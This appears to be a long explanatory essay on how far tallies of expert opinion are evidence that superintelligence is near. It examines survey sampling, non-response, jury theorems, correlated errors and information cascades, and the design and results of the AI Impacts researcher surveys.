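# Judging whether superintelligence is near by counting experts

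## What it means to count experts on whether superintelligence is near

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters disagree about how soon anyone will build it, and most people following the debate lack the training to check the arguments. Many of them count experts instead, comparing how many informed people say that superintelligence is near (the yes-sayers) with how many say that it is not (the no-sayers). Such a count is a tally, whether a research group compiles it from thousands of questionnaires or a newspaper reader keeps it in his head.

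The news of November 2026 shows why people resort to counting experts. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Elon Musk, who has large investments in AI, responded that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there are still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reported the exchange, along with the view of Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. In the same week, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said it might come as soon as the following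 year. Readers who don't know the mathematics or the machine learning may not be able to tell whether the proof or the lack of self-driving cars is better evidence of how near superintelligence is.

Counting experts may help us judge whether superintelligence is near, depending on which question they answered, who chose them, and what rule turned each answer into a yes or a no.

### Superintelligence, AGI and HLMI

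Writers on the subject define superintelligence in much the same way. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project defines it as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It is AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks, though its definitions vary more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses the term for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

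AI Impacts, a research project, has used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016, though at least one earlier survey also used it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the project's first survey, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Read literally, this is a stricter test than Alexander's, because machines fail it if people still do even one task better or more cheaply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey, defines HLMI more loosely as machines that can do all or almost all tasks that humans can do now, with no condition about cost.

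Most studies ask about AGI or HLMI rather than superintelligence, and experts also disagree about how long it would take to get from one to the other. In a survey of 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence exists, then asked how likely it was that a machine which "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of study notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, respondents put the chance at 10% within two years and 75% within 30. The notes also give their median date for an even chance of human-level AI, which was 2040. Multiplying 50% by 75% gives roughly 37% as a floor for the chance of superintelligence by 2070, if the length of the gap does not depend on when it begins. The 2040 date is for human-level AI,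 so using it as the date for superintelligence may give the wrong decade.

Alexander expects a shorter wait. He gives even odds that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive less than four years after AGI. He also gives even odds that AI meeting a more demanding standard, which he names after Bostrom, will arrive less than ten years after AGI. That AI could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. So one person can give two quite different dates for things that headline writers would call superintelligence.

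A few polls ask about AGI and superintelligence separately. The publication Cybernews put both questions to 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, while only 5.9%, about six people, said the same of superintelligence. The poll was small and informal, so the percentages aren't very reliable, but the gap between them is still a reason not to treat an answer about AGI as an answer about superintelligence.

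### Kinds of count

In a survey, the organisers send one questionnaire to everyone on a list, as AI Impacts does with researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In a forecasting panel, recruited members estimate the probability of events happening by given dates, usually in several rounds. An interview study covers fewer people and records their reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke with 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. An open letter collects signatures under a fixed text, such as the one-sentence statement of 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. For a list of quoted names, a journalist or campaigner gathers public remarks. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* has five names, and Zeteo's *The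 AI Apocalypse?* (2026) has nine.

A reader can count the people who signed a letter or list, but not those who saw it and declined or were never asked, so the count doesn't show what share of experts agree.

### Forecasts, medians and samples

An expert who is unsure when something will happen can give a probability forecast, which is more informative than a single year because it gives the chance that the event will happen by each of several dates, such as 2030 and 2040. The year at which her chance reaches 50% is her own median. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and published results often report the group's median of these individual medians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks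 that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (a person selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) gives 2028, and the median member of the public gives 2037.

A group median doesn't show how much the experts disagree. If every expert who gave a date after 2030 moved it into the next century, the median would still be 2030.

The sampling frame, the list of people from which a survey draws those it invites, can determine much of the result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes Müller and Bostrom's survey on this ground. Of its 170 respondents, 29 came from a ranking of the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI, where one would expect to find people who think AGI is coming. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found direct evidence that such choices matter when they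 put the same questions to people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Every forecast differed between conferences by a statistically significant amount, and people at the HLAI conference, a meeting on human-level AI, gave earlier dates and were more confident in them.

Choosing between company staff and academics raises the same difficulty. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge University, suggested in Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies that build on them. That would produce a gap in opinion even if both groups knew the same things. Company researchers may also see better evidence, and we cannot tell which explanation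 is right by counting opinions.

Then there are the people who never reply. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer, and non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. The interview study gives numbers to work with. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, a response rate of about 14%. Of the 25, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which is 80%. What share of all 182 would have agreed? If none of the 157 others did, the answer is 11%. If all of them did, it is 97%. Neither extreme is likely, and if the people who agreed to talk were typical of the rest, 80% is about right. A low response rate does not prove bias. It means that the count alone cannot rule bias out, and somebody has to look for it by other means. (Field and colleagues were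 after a range of perspectives and reasons, for which 25 people may be plenty.)

### How a forecast becomes a yes or a no

Alexander wrote his post after a quarrel with someone who had misread his views on AI. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Those views are easy to misread because it is unclear whether they count as a yes when experts are asked if superintelligence is near.

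Anyone who wants to put him in a column has to make two choices that his forecast does not settle. One is the cutoff year, meaning how soon counts as "near". The other is the probability he must reach by then. Here is what becomes of him under nine combinations:

| "Near" means by | 25% is enough | 50% is enough | 75% is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | yes | no | no |
| 2034 | yes | yes | no |
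| 2045 | yes | yes | yes |

His opinion is the same in every cell. Two journalists could quote the same post accurately, one listing him among those who think AGI may be a year away and the other among those who doubt it. The middle cell also depends on the exact rule and question. If the rule is "more likely than not" instead of "at least even", he counts as a no for 2034. He also counts as a no if the question is about AI smarter than the top geniuses, because he expects that to come after AGI and so must give it less than a 50% chance by 2034.

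Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers loses even more information when we count a whole group. Suppose ten experts each put the chance of AGI by some year at 40%. If we count anyone above 50% as a yes and anyone below as a no, the tally is ten to nil against, which looks like a settled consensus that AGI will not arrive by then. Now suppose that four experts are certain it will and six are certain it will not. The tally is six to four against, which looks like a live dispute, but the average probability is still 40%. A person at 49% and a person at 1% both count as a no, so we can infer little from the size of a majority about how confident its members are.

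A related mistake is to treat the date in a title as the writers' median forecast. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that presented it on Alexander's blog, reports that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that speed-up moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. His median could be later than that because a long tail of late dates moves the median later without changing the most likely year. A count of experts who gave at least even odds of the speed-up by 2027 would therefore have listed Kokotajlo himself as a "no" when the scenario came out.

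### What a tally might be for

How much these defects matter depends on the purpose of the count, which might be to estimate a date for superintelligence, to show that a view is not fringe, or to decide whether precaution is warranted.

Estimating a date is the most demanding use of an expert count. The sample has to resemble the people whose judgement matters, the question has to be about the right event, and the experts have to be good at this sort of prediction, which is a separate skill from building AI. An error in any of these directly shifts the estimated date. Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone, with the definition held fixed, can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, which is most or all of the difference between a forecast of five years and one of twenty.

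A view is not fringe if a fair number of well-informed people hold it. Showing this takes much less evidence than predicting a date, and the conclusion survives errors that would make a predicted date useless. Suppose a survey goes to 800 researchers, of whom 100 expect superintelligence within ten years and 700 do not. Those who expect it are keener on the subject, so 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The organisers receive 30 yes answers and 70 no answers, and report that 30% of researchers expect superintelligence within ten years. The true share is 12.5%, so the survey is wrong by a factor of more than two, but one researcher in eight is still far too many for the view to be fringe. Similarly, even if everyone who declined to take part in the interview study disagreed, 20 researchers would still share the concern.

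Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, uses expert opinion in this modest way. He considers the beliefs that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will then change very fast. He says one cannot dismiss these beliefs as the talk of charlatans, because many well-informed people take them seriously, including pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records. That is a reason to hear the arguments, but it leaves open whether they are right. The people counted need relevant knowledge, since almost any belief has some educated adherents, and they need to hold the view in question. Lists of experts often include people who have not expressed that view. The five experts in the International Business Times article disagree about the odds of disaster. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate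 and pioneer of neural networks, calls a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade not unreasonable, but that figure does not say when he expects superintelligence.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If a preparation costs C and would avert a fraction r of a harm costing L, it is worthwhile on average when p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of the harm. If the harm is a hundred times as costly as the preparation and the preparation averts a tenth of it, the threshold for p is 10%. The ten experts at 40% would all clear that threshold if they thought AGI would bring the harm with it, but the tally counts them as saying no because its cutoff is even odds, which is the wrong cutoff for this decision.

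Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks AGI deserves planning, even if it comes much later than company heads expect. He told Fortune that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, or of another giant pandemic, "we'd put some time into planning for it". Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare without first agreeing on how likely it is.

This reasoning can justify too much if L can grow without limit, because any imaginable catastrophe would then call for action, however large C is. It is more convincing for preparations with a small C than for those with a large one, such as halting development, where people also dispute r. Experts can help estimate p and perhaps r. They have less authority on how to weigh a harm against the benefits that a precaution would forgo. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist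 could accept the same forecast and reasonably act differently.

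## When a majority of experts is evidence

Counting experts can help us estimate a date or choose a precaution only if the number who believe a claim is connected to whether it is true. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out one set of conditions under which it is. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, is still the usual starting point for arguing that a majority is more trustworthy than its individual members.

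### Condorcet's jury theorem

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers to a question. He assumed that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. He also assumed that they are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, the group's chance of being right rises with its size (leaving ties aside) and approaches certainty.

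Suppose 11 experts vote on whether superintelligence will exist by 2035, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so we add up the chances of six, seven and so on up to 11:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k = 6 to 11

This comes to about 75%. With 101 such experts it is about 98%.

If each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time and the majority in a group of 101 about 2% of the time, so it would be better to ask just one expert. A coin flip is right 50% of the time on a question with two answers, so experts who do worse than that must be relying on something misleading, such as a few years of fast progress just before a long stall.

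Those percentages apply before anyone has seen the votes. After that, the odds depend on the margin. If both answers were equally likely at the start, each vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A 6–5 split and a 51–50 split therefore both give odds of 1.5 to 1, the same as a single expert's vote. A 550–450 split would give odds of 1.5^100 to 1, or about 400 quadrillion to one. Nobody would be that sure of something because 55% of experts believed it. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the thousand experts make their mistakes independently.

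Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are in fundamental tension. This tension could arise in AI because researchers become competent by reading the same papers, learning the same methods and watching the same systems improve, which also makes their errors correlated.

### How much shared error costs

According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, philosophers who argue about whether numbers matter have not estimated how much damage dependence does. Statisticians have a formula that gives a rough idea. Suppose that every expert's forecast of a date misses by an error with two parts, one that all the experts share and one of her own. Averaging many forecasts cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part untouched. If ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the average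 of n forecasts is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. The table gives it for other combinations.

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
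| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

However many experts take part, the effective number of independent opinions never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds less than one independent opinion. If individual forecasts are typically off by 20 years, the average of 1,000 forecasts would typically be off by about eight months if they were independent, but by more than six years at a correlation of 0.1.

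The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for forecasts of superintelligence, so 0.1 is an illustration. We can't estimate ρ from a single survey, because a shared error moves all the answers in the same direction and leaves the spread between them unchanged. Estimating it would require asking the same people many questions and waiting for the outcomes.

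### Information cascades

Errors can become linked even when every expert starts with her own evidence and reasons well. Suppose experts announce in turn whether superintelligence is near. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and each hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an expert follows her own private evidence.

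Suppose the first two experts announce that superintelligence is near. The third may have evidence that it is far off, but she can infer that the first two had evidence that it is near, so she sensibly announces that it is near too. The fourth is in the same position, since he knows that the third would have said this whatever her evidence was. Everyone after them also says "near", and none of their evidence becomes public. Economists call this an information cascade.

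There is a 36% chance that the first two experts are both right and a 16% chance that they are both wrong. If they disagree, their announcements cancel out and the process restarts with the next pair. The cascade therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. That is better than one expert but far worse than the 98% that 101 independent voters would reach. A thousand people may end up agreeing almost unanimously and still provide only as much evidence as two independent experts who agree.

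Someone who announced her own evidence, whatever others had said before her, would be wrong more often, but those after her would be better informed. Writers on the subject often cite cascades to show that what is rational for a group can differ from what is rational for its members. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, suggest treating cascades as a problem of cooperation in the pursuit of knowledge.

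In an information cascade, people follow earlier verdicts without seeing the evidence behind them. AI experts are not quite in this position, because they publish arguments as well as verdicts, and a forecaster who says 55% reveals more about her evidence than one who says "yes". New results can also break a cascade. But if a researcher read other people's forecasts the week before a survey, filling it in by herself doesn't make her answer independent.

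### Would the tally look different if superintelligence were far off?

Correlation is one reason why a majority might say that superintelligence is near whether or not it is. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers all such reasons at once. Call the claim that superintelligence is near H and the tally T. Then:

odds of H after the tally = odds of H before × P(T if H is true) / P(T if H is false)

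If the tally would be equally likely whether superintelligence is near or far off, the fraction is 1 and the tally is not evidence, however large the majority.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a newspaper feature in which seven out of ten experts say it will arrive by then. She guesses that such a feature had a 60% chance of appearing if they are right. She puts the chance at 40% if they are wrong, because companies would still be raising money and editors would still like dramatic quotations. Dividing 60% by 40% gives 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 4 and her probability rises to about 27%.

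Now suppose the 70% came from a careful random sample of researchers. She thinks this result had a 60% chance if superintelligence is near and only a 10% chance if it is not. The fraction is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and her probability rises to 60%. The majority is the same size in both cases, but she has much better reason to think the random sample would have come out differently if superintelligence were far off.

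P(T if H is false), the probability that most experts would say superintelligence is near when it isn't, is usually the harder number to estimate. It should be high if researchers gave similar answers in decades when superintelligence was far off. Likewise, a majority saying no is weak evidence if most experts would fail to notice superintelligence coming, because they would say no either way.

### Goldman, Coady and Lackey on followers

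Philosophers have argued for more than 20 years about whether an expert who merely follows another adds any evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. He uses Bayes' theorem to argue that once we have taken the guru's opinion into account, even a thousand disciples should not make us more confident.

Let X and Y be two experts who both believe H. The weight of their joint belief is a product of two ratios:

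[P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H if X does and H is false)]

Suppose X is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The ratio for X is then 0.8/0.2, or 4. If Y follows X blindly, Y's ratio is 1 and the total is still 4. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right but only 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's ratio is 1.5 and the total is 6. If Y is as reliable as X and independent of X, the total is 16.

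A second expert who agrees with the first can add evidence without working in isolation. Goldman allows that the second expert might run a separate experiment, or might listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered and find that they fail. He thinks a novice can often presume that scientists criticise one another in this way, so near-unanimity among them may well be good evidence. He is much more doubtful when the camps are closer in size, as they are on superintelligence. A small camp can then outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent. For example, Goldman says creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

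In a footnote, Goldman reports a suggestion by the philosopher John Pollock that we may treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. That might let us treat a majority as evidence in a field we know nothing about. But we know that AI researchers share sources and employers.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the dispute, describe his example of a weather forecaster. The people who trust her may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust gives us a reason to believe her. Coady later applied the idea to climate change. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive: even if most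 climate scientists rely on a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues are worth relying on.

Both Goldman and Coady can be right, because an expert's followers can be evidence of the expert's reliability without adding any further evidence about H. Suppose we think X is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or only 50%. We should then expect X to be right 65% of the time, which gives X's opinion a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. If enough good judges of experts trust X, we may become sure that X is right 80% of the time, which raises the ratio to 4. More followers can't raise it further unless some of them have checked H for themselves.

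Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. Barnett explains it in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Lackey holds that Chad's agreement adds some support if he has checked Beth's answer, or at least has reason to think Beth is reliable, and that if he copies blindly, he isn't rational enough to count as Beth's equal. Lackey concludes that we don't need a special rule against counting dependent opinions among equals.

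Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is equally rational. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, while one woman, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. The millions say a chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. Barnett thinks we should be undecided, because each side relies on a single method and the two methods are equally reliable. On his view, an additional opinion counts only to the extent that we could not have predicted it from the opinions we already had.

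This also explains why Lackey's careful follower can seem to add something. If we didn't know whether Chad would find Beth reliable, his agreement gives us new information. If we already knew that he trusted her, his trust may still support her answer, but his agreement this time adds nothing.

Suppose 500 employees of an AI company agree with its chief scientist that superintelligence is near. As Coady would point out, they may be good judges of his reliability. But if the company mostly attracts people who already agree with him, we could have predicted their answers, so their agreement adds little evidence. The same is true of 500 forecasters who all extended the same trend line, even if they have never met.

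Experts need not avoid talking to each other. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that statistical independence does not by itself make a group more reliable. Two experts who explain their reasoning to each other become more likely to agree, but they may also catch mistakes that each would have missed alone. Wright values experts who judge for themselves and bring different knowledge, because they can criticise a hypothesis from more directions than a group of identical experts, who would be like one person checking the same evidence repeatedly.

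However, it is not always reassuring when experts reach the same conclusion for different reasons. A commenter in *false majorities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concedes that nothing may be knowable about a subject if most experts agree on the conclusion but disagree about the argument for it. Suppose three experts say that superintelligence is near, each for a reason that the other two reject. The conclusion then has unanimous support even though a majority rejects every argument for it.

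### When expert judgement is reliable

Independence doesn't help if the experts are bad at the task. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of expert judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied its successes among people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. How confident the expert feels is not a good guide to whether the intuition is right.

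James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions in *Competence in Experts* (1992). Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tend to perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tend to perform badly. He argued that experts do better when their task repeats itself, gives them feedback, can be broken into parts, and concerns physical things more than human behaviour.

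A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and over the years she learns how often it rains when she says 70%. Nobody has had this kind of practice at predicting the arrival of superintelligence, because it has never happened. The date also depends on human behaviour, including how much investors spend and what governments allow. For these reasons, a researcher's hunch about the date deserves little trust, however good she is at building AI.

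Some first-ever events can still be predicted. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team predicted quite accurately how large a pile of uranium and graphite had to be to sustain the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, because they had measured how neutrons behaved in smaller piles. They could rely on a well-tested theory instead of repeated experience. There is no comparable theory of how much computing power or which methods would produce superintelligence.

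Experts do get feedback on some related questions. Researchers soon learn whether a training method worked, and forecasters can predict next year's AI test scores and later check them. People who predict such results well have shown skill. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to predicting an event that may be decades away, and the main evidence is the record of past forecasts.

### Which experts should count

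AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, but the arrival of superintelligence also depends on money, electricity, chips and politics. The claim that the world will soon change beyond recognition also conflicts with what many economists and historians believe about the future. A critic might compare asking only AI researchers to asking only Bible scholars whether the Bible describes God correctly. People often study the Bible because they already believe in it, and scholars of other religions would also have relevant views.

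Counting a wider group of people is a problem because nearly everyone has views about the future, and it isn't clear who is an expert on it. A historian may know a great deal about earlier technologies but very little about what AI systems can do. Adding her vote to an AI researcher's as if both had the same knowledge would not improve the count.

It makes more sense to split the question and ask each group about the part it knows. AI researchers might put the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at 50% if investment keeps growing. Economists and energy specialists might give a 60% chance that investment will keep growing. If superintelligence would otherwise be very unlikely by then, the overall chance is about 30%. A simple vote among all of them would not show the reasons for that figure.

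People's religious beliefs depend heavily on where they live. A person in Bangkok is much more likely to be a Buddhist than a person in Arkansas, and the difference has little to do with evidence. Schools of thought in economics and statistics have also clustered around particular universities. Barnett's reasoning suggests giving less weight to an expert's agreement with her colleagues when we can predict her opinion from where she works. The differences that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found between conferences are a reason for similar caution, although people at different conferences may also have known different things.

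### Four tests for a tally

These considerations give four tests for any count of experts on superintelligence:

- Representative sample: do the people who answered resemble the whole group whose opinion we want, or did the organisers or the respondents' own enthusiasm select them?
- Same question: did everyone answer about the same event and the same date, and was the event superintelligence or something that might come years earlier?
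- Independence: after reading the first ten answers and the reasons for them, how well could we have predicted the next hundred?
- Proven skill: have these people, or others using their methods, done better than a simple rule such as extending a trend on similar questions that have since been settled?

A tally that fails one test can still be useful. If a survey reached too many company employees, its organisers can give the other answers more weight, and if it asked about AGI, we can add an estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence. A lack of skill is harder to correct. Under Condorcet's theorem, if voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

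## Surveys of AI researchers: who is asked and who answers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Her team takes more care than most in choosing whom to ask and getting them to answer, so the survey is a good test of how representative a count of experts can be.

### How AI Impacts runs its survey

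Grace's team defines an AI researcher as anyone who published in the previous year at one of a few leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The team individually emails every author whose address it can find, which in 2023 meant about 20,000 people. Using a fixed rule keeps the organisers from picking people whose views they like. But it also gives a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same weight as a famous professor, and it excludes researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

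The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays participants. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, mentions sending $50 each to about 2,000 people. The payment is meant to attract researchers who would not spend 15 minutes on the subject without it. Before the launch, trial respondents talk aloud as they work through the questionnaire, so that the team can learn how they interpret the questions.

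Respondents who start the survey see a random selection of its questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets the team ask more questions without making the survey longer. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about the full automation of labor (FAOL), a similar-sounding milestone that gets much later dates. Because the assignment is random, each of these subgroups should resemble the whole. Only about a quarter of respondents answered one of the questions about human extinction because the rest received one of two other versions, but some critics thought the rest had skipped it.

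Respondents forecast when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averages the curves, and publishes the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

### The dates from four rounds

| Round | Venues | Respondents analysed | 50% date for HLMI |
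|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2059 date comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives 2060 for the same survey round.

AI Impacts published the December 2024 round 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If such mistakes were equally common among the people who never replied, the response rate among eligible researchers was also about 10%. Researchers gave the 2042 estimate before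 they had seen any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years are time that passed, and the other 19 are a change in the forecast. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the team also began recruiting from six venues instead of two. The new venues don't seem to be the cause, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

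A single date doesn't show how uncertain respondents were about it. In 2023, the average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so a reader who thinks a 10% chance is enough to call HLMI near would count the average respondent among those who say it is near.

These dates are not for superintelligence either. In the 2023 round the team also asked how likely it was that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years and 30 years after HLMI. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Multiplying the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 by that 60%, as with Müller and Bostrom's figures, gives a floor of roughly 30% for the chance of superintelligence by 2077, again supposing that the length of the gap does not depend on when it begins. The same people's answers from the same month could also be reported as "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047", which gives a very different impression.

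### Grace's reply to the non-response objection

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts emailed took the survey. Non-response bias could skew the results if people who worry about AI were more likely to answer than others.

Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or even high. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This is a fair answer to the charge of sloppiness, but it doesn't settle whether the results are biased, since the other surveys could be biased too.

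Grace's figures on drop-out are more useful. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. So the questions about extinction did not drive many researchers to quit. Grace also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped a question about extinction were all the least worried people in the sample. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the reported answers, which is still 5%.

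About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see only three pages before they have to answer something, and only the third mentions extinction. But most researchers who decline never open the survey, so drop-out figures can't show what they think.

The team looked up the available demographic details of many of those people. Women were 66% as likely to take part as researchers in general, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part. The team also compared the answers of groups that might recognise AI Impacts and its links to the AI safety community (people whose work is reducing catastrophic risk from AI) with those of groups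 that probably wouldn't. Researchers from industry and from universities, and those who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia, all gave a median risk of at least 5%.

Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About 10% called this a particular interest, which she treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey because they are worried about it.

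People who chose to attend an event on AI existential risk gave quite different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at such an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey, but a gap that large suggests that the AI Impacts respondents are not mostly people like these attendees.

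Researchers who have thought little about the topic but answer anyway may still differ from those who have thought little about it and don't answer. Grace has ruled out one cause of bias, worried researchers being more likely to respond, and has good evidence that the median risk estimate would be about 5% without them. She has not shown that nonrespondents agree with respondents.

### How far the reply carries over to dates

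Grace was defending the survey's figures on risk. Some of her arguments are weaker when applied to the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which matters more for judging whether superintelligence is near.

The drop-out figures are almost the same here. The most frequently skipped question was when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, but 90% of those who saw it still answered.

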